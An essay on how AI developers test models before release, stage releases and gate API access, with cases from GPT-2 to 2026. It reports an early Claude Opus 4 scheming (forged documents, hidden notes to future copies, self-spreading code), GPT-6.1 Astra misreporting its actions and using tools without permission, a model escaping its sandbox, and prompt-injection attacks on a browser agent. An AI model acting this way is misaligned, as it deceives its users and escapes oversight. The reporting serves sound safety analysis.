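The same kind of review has stopped faulty models. In spring 2025, Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early version of Claude Opus 4 to test for scheming, in which a model deceives people while working towards a goal of its own. The model schemed so often that Apollo advised against deploying that version, to the public or inside Anthropic. In some tests it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading code.

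Anthropic's system card, published with the finished model in May 2025, reports the advice and offers an explanation for the scheming. The early version followed harmful instructions in a system prompt far too readily, partly because staff had accidentally left out a set of training examples. In many of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal at any cost, so this fault made the scheming look worse than it would have been in ordinary use. Anthropic fixed the problem and concluded from its own tests that it was largely gone in later versions.

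The case shows the value of letting outsiders review a model before it is finished, while there is still time to retrain it. But Apollo could advise against deployment but not prevent it, and Anthropic judged when the fault was fixed. The public learned of the warning because Anthropic chose to publish it.

OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it scrapped a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The model wrote better than the company's earlier models and could complete more difficult tasks from start to finish without help. But according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told The Wall Street Journal that it had got worse in two ways. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also continued with tasks without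 asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this could be unsafe.

These faults matter more in an agent, a model that carries out steps on a computer, than in a chatbot. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder needs to know that it will stay in that folder and accurately report what it deleted. If it does neither, the user may not discover the damage for weeks.

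OpenAI had been checking for this. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released at the start of September, reported results from a new suite of alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. GPT-6 Astra had stayed within its authorised scope better than an earlier model. The next version did worse, and OpenAI could see the drop because it had a test for it. In April 2025, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, only a group of testers who felt vaguely uneasy. By September 2026, it had test scores and had promised to treat deception, among other problems, as a reason to block a launch.

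The circumstances also made it easier for OpenAI to hold the model back. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and OpenAI had launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The company was giving up an improvement rather than its only product. It was also under public pressure after a summer of misbehaving agents, and the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The decision was still real, but a developer's review might be less able to stop the first release of the autumn than the fourth.

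The Associated Press called the decision a delay and The Wall Street Journal called it a cancellation. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) notes that neither the Journal nor The Washington Post reported a new date. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

### Time for testing

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests for the original GPT-4o to meet a launch date in May. People familiar with the matter said the company had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Staff squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. One source said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

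OpenAI reported working with more than 70 outside experts for this same launch. Both accounts can be true, because the red-teaming had started on earlier versions and the rush came at the end. A week may be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to act on a bad result, which could mean retraining the model and testing it again.

About a week after that launch, OpenAI wrote that it would need to allow "additional time for safety testing before major launches". But in April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups now had days for work that had once taken months, and that some testers had less than a week with its o3 model. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which was released in 2023. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the work, so a test lasting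 a few days would presumably have missed them.

OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had balanced speed and thoroughness well. The claim is plausible for scored tests with fixed questions, which a computer can run overnight, but less convincing for red-teaming, where people need time to learn how a new model behaves.

The Financial Times also questioned which version of a model gets tested. Evaluators often receive a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, and a former OpenAI employee called it bad practice to release a different version from the one tested. OpenAI said the checkpoints were basically identical to the released models. The early and final versions of Claude Opus 4 differed a great deal, and the public benefited from the changes. But later training can also introduce a fault, as it did with the GPT-4o update.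 Testing early versions gives developers time to fix them, but somebody has to test the final version as well.

Competition shortens the time for review. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies measure their risks against each other's, standards could fall across the industry without any company deciding to lower them. OpenAI's leaders have acknowledged the problem. According to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026), Sam Altman discussed a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival companies at a staff meeting in September 2026. A company that waits alone bears the cost of the delay and loses customers to its competitors.

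### The pauses of late 2026

A review before launch assumes that a model is harmless until people can use it. Events in summer 2026 made that assumption hard to maintain and gave developers a different reason to slow down. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where staff had been running it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited a security incident involving Hugging Face and early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

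OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses reward signals, for two weeks on models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of a leading developer delaying a model because of its hacking ability. The delay was short, and GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, first to a limited set of organisations.

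On 28 September, the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that engineers make for an aircraft or a nuclear plant. OpenAI called this an aspiration that it could not yet meet. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, similarly warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them.

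OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, use inside the company and release to customers. During research, models train without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff test a model's alignment before it is used widely inside the company, and monitor it closely afterwards. OpenAI adds further protections against misuse when it releases a model to customers. The company said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

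Six days later, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

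Employees who have worked with these models know more about them than any outsider, so their doubts deserve weight. But readers of a press report on staff opinion cannot tell how widespread the doubts are or whether the tests behind them were sound. The doubts also expose a gap in a review built around launch, because a company may decide not to release a model but still use it to write code and run experiments. That spares the public direct contact with the model but still exposes the company's own systems to it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

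On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so it could work on security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

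The 14-day wait adds a checkpoint between finishing a model and using it inside the company, where there was often none. Two weeks is long enough to run a prepared set of tests, but GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some of its dangerous capabilities. The pause on general release has no fixed end date, which removes one source of pressure on the testers. Anthropic set the condition for ending the pause and can change that condition.

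## Staged release: what early, limited access found

Staged release means giving a model, or weaker versions of it, to growing groups of users, with time to study it between steps. In 2019 OpenAI published weaker versions of GPT-2 before the full one. In most later cases, from the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 to GPT-5.6 in summer 2026, the developer has given a single model to a small group, then to more people.

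Releasing a weaker version first shows how people use the technology, but the full model may have abilities that the weaker one lacks. Giving a small group the full model avoids that problem, though its members may not behave like the public. It also matters whether the developer can withdraw a model after releasing it. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, so if it found a problem with one size, it could delay the next size but couldn't recall the weights people already had.

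### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 continues text that someone gives it. It could write several coherent paragraphs, but then often drifted into non sequiturs. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions at first and let a few news outlets try a demonstration. It released the other three versions over the next nine months.

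| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | About a quarter |
| August | 774 million | About half |
| November | 1.5 billion | All |

OpenAI partly improvised the release schedule. It first withheld the full model and began to speak of a "staged release" only in May, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

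*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the time. In May it published sample text from all four versions of GPT-2, so that outsiders could practise telling the unreleased models' output from human writing. It also formed partnerships with four research institutions, under a non-commercial legal agreement or through a secure interface for generating text. Researchers at Cornell University studied how readily people believed GPT-2's articles, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use the model. A University of Oregon group examined its biases. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the model's output after the model had been trained further. OpenAI was therefore staging the release by audience as well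 as by size, since these partners could study the full model while the public had only smaller ones.

OpenAI's staff also watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They found no direct misuse of GPT-2 in public forums, but some people discussed misusing it and a few announced plans to do so. The discussion had declined by mid-May. The participants showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI attributed their interest to press coverage of the launch.

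That is decent evidence about amateurs and spammers, who tend to talk in public, but much weaker evidence about state-backed groups, which have more skill and no reason to plan on an open forum. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

The partners' work was more informative. OpenAI reported in August that in one Cornell test, 72% of a group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of GPT-2's articles to imitate how a disinformation campaign might work. In another test with hand-picked samples, readers found the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The two largest versions scored about 75%, statistically similar to the real newspaper.

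The Cornell researchers then tested more of the output, without a person selecting it first. The improvement from the 774-million version to the 1.5-billion version was smaller than the improvement from the previous version to the 774-million one. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story was plausible. The smaller gain was relevant to the November decision, because withholding the full model would achieve little if it was only slightly more persuasive than one already in circulation. But it also suggests that OpenAI had already released most of the persuasive power in August, before the full release that looked like the bigger step.

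Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it picked up the nuances of each ideology fairly quickly. An existing detector, Grover, missed most of the resulting text. But it almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated, so flags on even one or two per cent of a network's posts would be reason to suspect the whole network.

Detecting machine-written text was harder than the detectors' accuracy suggests. OpenAI found that current detectors had accuracy in the low to mid 90 percent range and estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99%. If a machine wrote 10,000 of a million posts, a detector that correctly classifies 95% of both human and machine posts would catch 9,500 of the machine's posts but also flag 49,500 human ones. About five in six of its flags would be false. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag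 990 human posts.

OpenAI's best detector identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy. On text generated without restrictions on word choice, a simpler detector scored 88% for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. Detectors trained on a smaller version's output also did worse on text from larger ones. Anyone who had developed a detector using the February model would have overestimated how well it would work on the one released in November.

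### The argument over GPT-2

Some researchers dismissed the staging as a publicity stunt. Others told MIT Technology Review that it was pointless because they could rebuild the model themselves. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had not been particularly useful because others could replicate the model, but that it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute had staged the release of Grover, approved of the gradual process but questioned the fanfare.

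Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2 after a master's degree at Brown University, argued more specifically that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output. OpenAI's later tests partly contradict this. A detector built on RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, consistently outperformed one built on a GPT-2 of similar capacity. Researchers still needed samples of GPT-2's output to build such a detector, but OpenAI had published those in May.

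In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, Shevlane found that opponents of such restrictions mostly argued that nobody could control AI, and seldom that it was harmless. Shevlane thinks they had a point about their own field, where many separate groups can build the same system and have no obligations to one another. A staged release of published weights works only as long as the other groups hold back too.

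The lack of visible misuse doesn't settle who was right, because it would be expected both if the caution worked and if there had been little to fear.

By March 2025, OpenAI was describing the GPT-2 decision in *How we think about safety and alignment* as "outsized caution" from a period when it expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in one leap. On that view, a developer can only practice for the leap by treating today's modest systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI had since come to see AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. This would let a developer release each system, learn from what goes wrong and make the next one safer, an approach OpenAI calls iterative deployment.

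Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, objected publicly. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage described the release as iterative deployment. He said OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and that this approach had not depended on expecting a sudden leap. He was more worried about the burden of proof. Under the new account, it seemed that people would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to act on a concern and should "otherwise, just keep shipping".

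The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI's stated concerns were fake news, impersonation and spam, all of which a modest model could produce. There is also some support for the company's version. Jack Clark, then its policy director, said in August 2019 that people who succeeded in building AGI would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. GPT-2 was therefore partly a rehearsal, though a rehearsal is as useful for gradual change as for sudden change.

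In iterative deployment, a company can release a model to everyone and apply what it learns to the next model. In a staged release, it applies what it learns before most people get the current one. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. About seven weeks later, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, which it considered minor, and ordinary ChatGPT users discovered the flattery.

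OpenAI says in the same document that it might limit some future models to trusted users or constrained environments. It did so in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations.

### DALL·E 2 and the size of the sample

OpenAI had already released a hosted product to progressively larger groups in 2022. It announced DALL·E 2 on 6 April and gave a small group access. By 18 May, users had made more than three million images, and the company was preparing to admit up to 1,000 people a week from a waitlist. In July it began inviting a million people. It dropped the waitlist on 28 September, when more than 1.5 million users were making over two million images a day.

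The May update reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly as possible breaches of its content rules. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. That leaves fewer than 1.5 confirmed breaches per 10,000 images. At September's volume, the same rate would have meant up to 300 a day.

The rate might easily have risen with wider access, because the early users were on their best behaviour. They had waited for access and could lose it. The figure also leaves out any bad images that the systems failed to flag.

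Early users reported biased images, and in July OpenAI introduced a change to make pictures of people more varied when a request such as "firefighter" did not specify race or gender. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. A preview is well suited to finding this kind of fault because it appears in ordinary use and anyone looking at a page of pictures can see it.

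A preview is much less likely to reveal a rare fault. If a fault appears on average once in *n* uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in *m* independent trials is:

1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*m*

The term in brackets is the chance that a single trial goes well. Raising it to the power *m* gives the chance that every trial goes well, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one does not.

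| The fault appears once in | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 trials | In 10,000 trials | In 1 million trials | Expected cases in 1 billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 uses | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 1 million |
| 10,000 uses | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 million uses | 0.1% | 1% | 63% | 1,000 |

Ten thousand trials will almost certainly reveal a fault that occurs once in a thousand uses, but have only about a 1% chance of revealing one that occurs once in a million. A billion uses would produce that rarer fault about a thousand times. A developer needs about three million trials to have a 95% chance of catching it, which is about the number of images DALL·E 2's users had made by May.

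Users also have to notice a fault and report it. If they do so in only one case in ten, the developer hears about a one-in-a-thousand fault on average once in 10,000 trials. The chance of hearing about it at all in that many trials drops from near certainty to 63%.

All of this assumes that the trials resemble later use. If testers never do what triggers a fault, adding more testers won't reveal it.

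### Bing Chat's early warnings

Microsoft opened a limited preview of its search assistant, Bing Chat, on 7 February 2023, with a waitlist. Within days, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot's replies turned into insults, threats and declarations of love. Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, described a two-hour exchange in which it repeatedly urged him to leave his wife.

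Microsoft published a review of the first week on 15 February. Testers in 169 countries had given a thumbs-up to 71% of the AI's answers. The company also found that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or lead to replies in a tone Microsoft hadn't intended. It admitted that it had not fully foreseen people using the product for general conversation and entertainment. Testing it like a search engine, with one or two questions per session, would not have revealed a problem that begins at the fifteenth question, however many tests were run.

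On 17 February, ten days after opening the preview, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. It began to relax the limits the following week. Microsoft could act quickly because it hosted the product, and the preview had far fewer users than a full launch would have had.

Microsoft had received warnings before the preview. It had been testing chatbots in Bing under the code name Sydney since late 2020, beginning in India. Its tests there in late 2022 included the early version of GPT-4 that its joint safety board with OpenAI had not reviewed. In November 2022 a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney was misbehaving. Sydney's replies, as quoted in the complaint, called the user foolish and insisted that nobody would listen to a report. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against rushing to release the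 chatbot without more training, because it might give inaccurate or bizarre answers.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true of a two-hour conversation about love, but a member of the public had described the hostility more than two months before the preview opened. It is not publicly known which model that person was using, or whether the complaint reached anyone who worked on Bing.

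Early users can report a fault, or publicise it as Bing's users did, but they generally have no power over when the developer gives more people access. In May 2022 Percy Liang and three colleagues at Stanford University proposed a board to review outside researchers' requests for access to unreleased models. Even then, the board would only have made recommendations, and the developer would have kept the final decision.

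### A browser agent with 1,000 users

Anthropic's staged release of a browser agent took a year and went better. In August 2025, *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced an extension that let Claude click buttons and fill in forms in a user's browser. Anthropic offered it to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan and planned to widen access as its defences improved.

The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for the model to follow. In one test before the pilot, a malicious email posing as an employer's asked for emails to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, and the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protections and 11.2% of the time with them. Even the lower rate is high for a program with access to someone's inbox,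 which is a good reason to start with 1,000 people rather than every subscriber.

To limit the damage an attack could do, Anthropic also asked for users whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, and it blocked financial sites. These precautions were sensible, but they made the pilot less informative about the uses in which an attack would do the most harm.

In November 2025 Anthropic moved the extension from research preview to beta and opened it to everyone on the Max plan. By then it had a new test, in which an automated attacker could make 100 attempts in each environment and combine techniques known to work. These attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 with the old protections and 1.4% of the time against the newer Opus 4.5 with improved protections.

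Even a 1.4% success rate is worrying because attackers can try again. By the same sampling formula, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1.4% chance of success, has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic itself wrote that a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk.

The extension next went to all paying customers, after being limited to people on a $200-a-month plan, according to Engadget's *Claude's Chrome plugin is now available to all paid users*. Anthropic made it generally available on paid plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the original test still succeeded against its newer models, so the company replaced that test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

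Opus 4.5 did badly again on the new test, where 16.7% of the attacks that reached it succeeded despite the strongest protections available in November 2025. It had looked nearly safe nine months earlier because the attacks were weaker. Newer models with newer protections did far better. No attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

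These rates come from Anthropic's own tests and do not count attacks on pilot users. Anthropic says it trains against attacks found through real-world monitoring, as well as those from red-teamers and automated attackers, but it is hard to tell how much the pilot users contributed. The clearer benefit was that Anthropic had a year to strengthen the product before general release. Pilot users could already opt into an experimental autonomous mode, but Anthropic made automatic approval the default only at general release, with a classifier checking each action against the user's request.

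### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that could use it to repair their own software before attackers had anything as good. The model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws in software.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners with access to Mythos Preview, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary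 to me*. Some people later got access to the model without authorisation.

Early on, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws by the time Anthropic announced them.

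By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

Mozilla could fix Firefox because its own staff maintain the code. Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

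The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counts 1,596 flaws of all severities reported and 97 patched as of that date. The newest figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), which covers flaws in open-source software found by any of its Claude models.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
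| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6%, but the number waiting for a patch had roughly tripled. Outside security firms had by then reviewed 6,376 candidates, or suspected flaws, and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and real flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, so it overstates the number of useful discoveries.

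Maintainers also receive many reports that no outside firm has checked. Of the 5,087 reported flaws, Anthropic sent 3,225 directly, sometimes because maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. After analysing 34, he concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six had low severity, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. This is only one project, but it shows how checking can shift from a wealthy developer to a volunteer.

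Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has been the programme's most persistent critic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, while the dashboard showed 629 on the same date. Anthropic should explain the discrepancy, though the patching rate is low on either count. Garrity also traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two.

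Garrity takes the second figure as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It might equally mean that defenders found the flaws first, which was the purpose of the project. Neither count includes the repairs that Glasswing partners made to their own private code, where the project probably did the most good. Anthropic reported in May that business customers using a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It said they were this fast largely because they were fixing their own code.

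Anthropic has widened access in steps. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August it made the successor model, Mythos 5, available through its security product (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). In October it moved the Glasswing members into a larger programme for vetted security professionals.

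These steps have been faster than the repairs. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Between late May and early November, open-source maintainers patched about three of the reported flaws a day. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open, even if Anthropic sent no more. Some of those reports will prove false, and maintainers will presumably fix the worst flaws first, so the danger could fall faster than the number of open reports.

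## API gating: from application review to identity checks

OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights, but it kept GPT-3's and, from June 2020, let customers use the model through an API.

The customer's software sends each request with a password-like key that identifies the account. The developer's servers check the key and how much of its allowance the account has used. One filter may check the request before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer before it reaches the customer. The developer can also keep a log. It can therefore turn customers away, limit their use, block particular requests, investigate afterwards and cancel keys. API gating means using these powers to decide who may use a model and for what, but none of them work on downloaded weights.

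### Structured access

Toby Shevlane set out the theory behind this arrangement in *Structured access* (2022). Under structured access, people use an AI system without getting a copy of it. The developer has to restrict what users can do with the system and stop them from undoing the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it.

In his doctoral thesis, Shevlane explains why published weights are so hard to restrict. A developer can't publish only the harmless part of a language model, because the same model can write both poems and spam. Microsoft tried a partial release with DialoGPT, a chatbot inspired by GPT-2, because it was worried about offensive replies. It published most of the model but left out the code for getting answers from it. The chatbot couldn't reply without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it in full.

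With an API, the developer can judge each application separately. It can approve a program that summarises meeting notes and refuse one that writes political adverts, although both run on the same model. It can also reverse a decision later. Shevlane relates this to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in 1980. The dilemma is that by the time people understand a technology's effects on society, it is usually too late to withdraw it. OpenAI could respond to misuse of GPT-2 only by delaying the release of the next larger version, but with GPT-3 it could observe how customers used the largest model and withdraw permission for a use that turned out badly.

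One objection is that a company's staff then decide what everyone else may do with the technology, and they have a financial interest in those decisions. Shevlane notes that banning a type of application after allowing it would disrupt paying customers, so the company is more likely to ask for changes instead. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over publishing the weights. The first was that selling access helped to pay for its research. The others were that few organisations could afford to run such large models, and that OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily through an API.

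The second reason was fair. Connor Leahy, whose open-source group EleutherAI was trying to build a free alternative to GPT-3, told Shevlane that running a model that size required hardware costing hundreds of thousands of dollars, and agreed that an API was in some ways more open.

### How OpenAI reviewed GPT-3 applications

OpenAI first offered GPT-3 in a private beta, and customers had to request access. They also had to pass what OpenAI called a production review before releasing an application to the public. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported that kind of use, how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it, and how the customer planned to handle misuse.

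Open-endedness mattered because an application that accepted any prompt and returned any amount of text would simply pass GPT-3 on to strangers. OpenAI preferred applications that kept to certain topics, limited the length of inputs and outputs, or had a person check the results.

The written rules became detailed. OpenAI prohibited applications that posted on social media, gave psychiatric help or checked people's credit, and it treated even search-engine optimisation for blogs as risky. Shevlane points out that OpenAI had not raised such risks with GPT-2, which could probably have done many of the same things. He suggests that people discuss risks in about as much detail as they can act on. OpenAI's only decision about GPT-2 was when to release each size, and a list of prohibited applications would not have helped with that.

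According to Shevlane's interviews, OpenAI staff compared an application with the rules and might ask for a change, such as making users log in. After launch, they sometimes got test accounts from the customer and tried to misuse the product. Staff from the policy, safety and other teams met regularly to discuss problem cases. Staff could also check automatically that an application always put a required instruction before the user's text. One interviewee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, described planning for developers who were "well-intentioned but lazy". OpenAI therefore gave them ready-made safety tools, including one that flagged toxic text, hoping they would choose the safest option if it was also the easiest.

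Quotas limited how many tokens (words or pieces of words) each customer could use, and customers had to apply for more. The quotas discouraged spam and made it harder to copy GPT-3 by training another model on its answers.

OpenAI could use the review to keep an application from the public, but it could not read everything that approved applications produced. By March 2021, according to VentureBeat, tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3, which ran in more than 300 applications and produced 4.5 billion words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so OpenAI would have needed 37,500 readers. It instead built classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort text into categories. One looked for political content, in case somebody used GPT-3 to write propaganda for an American presidential election.

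### Three applications

In April 2021, OpenAI found through monitoring that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked the game's makers to add a filter. Players complained about their privacy and about false alarms, including one over an "8-year-old laptop". An OpenAI interviewee told Shevlane that the company had anticipated problems with political content but was somewhat surprised by this case. Reviewing the game before launch would probably not have helped, because the game itself was harmless and the problem came from what some players typed.

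OpenAI closed another application completely. In 2020, the game designer Jason Rohrer used a borrowed log-in to build a chatbot service called Project December. Users could talk to a friendly character named Samantha or design their own characters, and one man made a close imitation of his dead fiancée. NDTV reported in 2021 that when OpenAI learned of the service, it told Rohrer to water it down or close it, and asked him to install an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused to install the tool, and OpenAI cut off his access.

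Project December let users create any character they liked, and OpenAI distrusted such open-ended services. It is less clear that closing it protected anyone. A man talking to an imitation of his fiancée is not sending spam, and he has good reason not to want a company scanning the conversation. OpenAI also acted late, though firmly, since the public had been using the service for months.

OpenAI missed a blog written with GPT-3 in summer 2020. Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, had no access to the model, but he found a PhD student who would run his prompts. For two weeks he published about one machine-written self-help post a day with very little editing, and one reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. OpenAI did not intervene, and Porr stopped when he had made his point.

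The posts were a problem because readers did not know that a machine had written them. OpenAI could not detect this from the text passing through its servers, and nothing in the posts looked like misuse. Porr and Rohrer were also both using somebody else's access, so OpenAI would have learned little about either of them by vetting the account holder.

### What OpenAI had caught by 2022

In November 2021, OpenAI (2021) dropped the waitlist for its API. Developers in supported countries could sign up and experiment immediately, although they still needed approval before launching an application. OpenAI also offered them a free content filter and published a list of prohibited content, including hate, harassment and malware. It banned adult content because its system couldn't yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

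OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its programming model. The misuse it found was much more varied, and included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI admitted that it had responded slowly to some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

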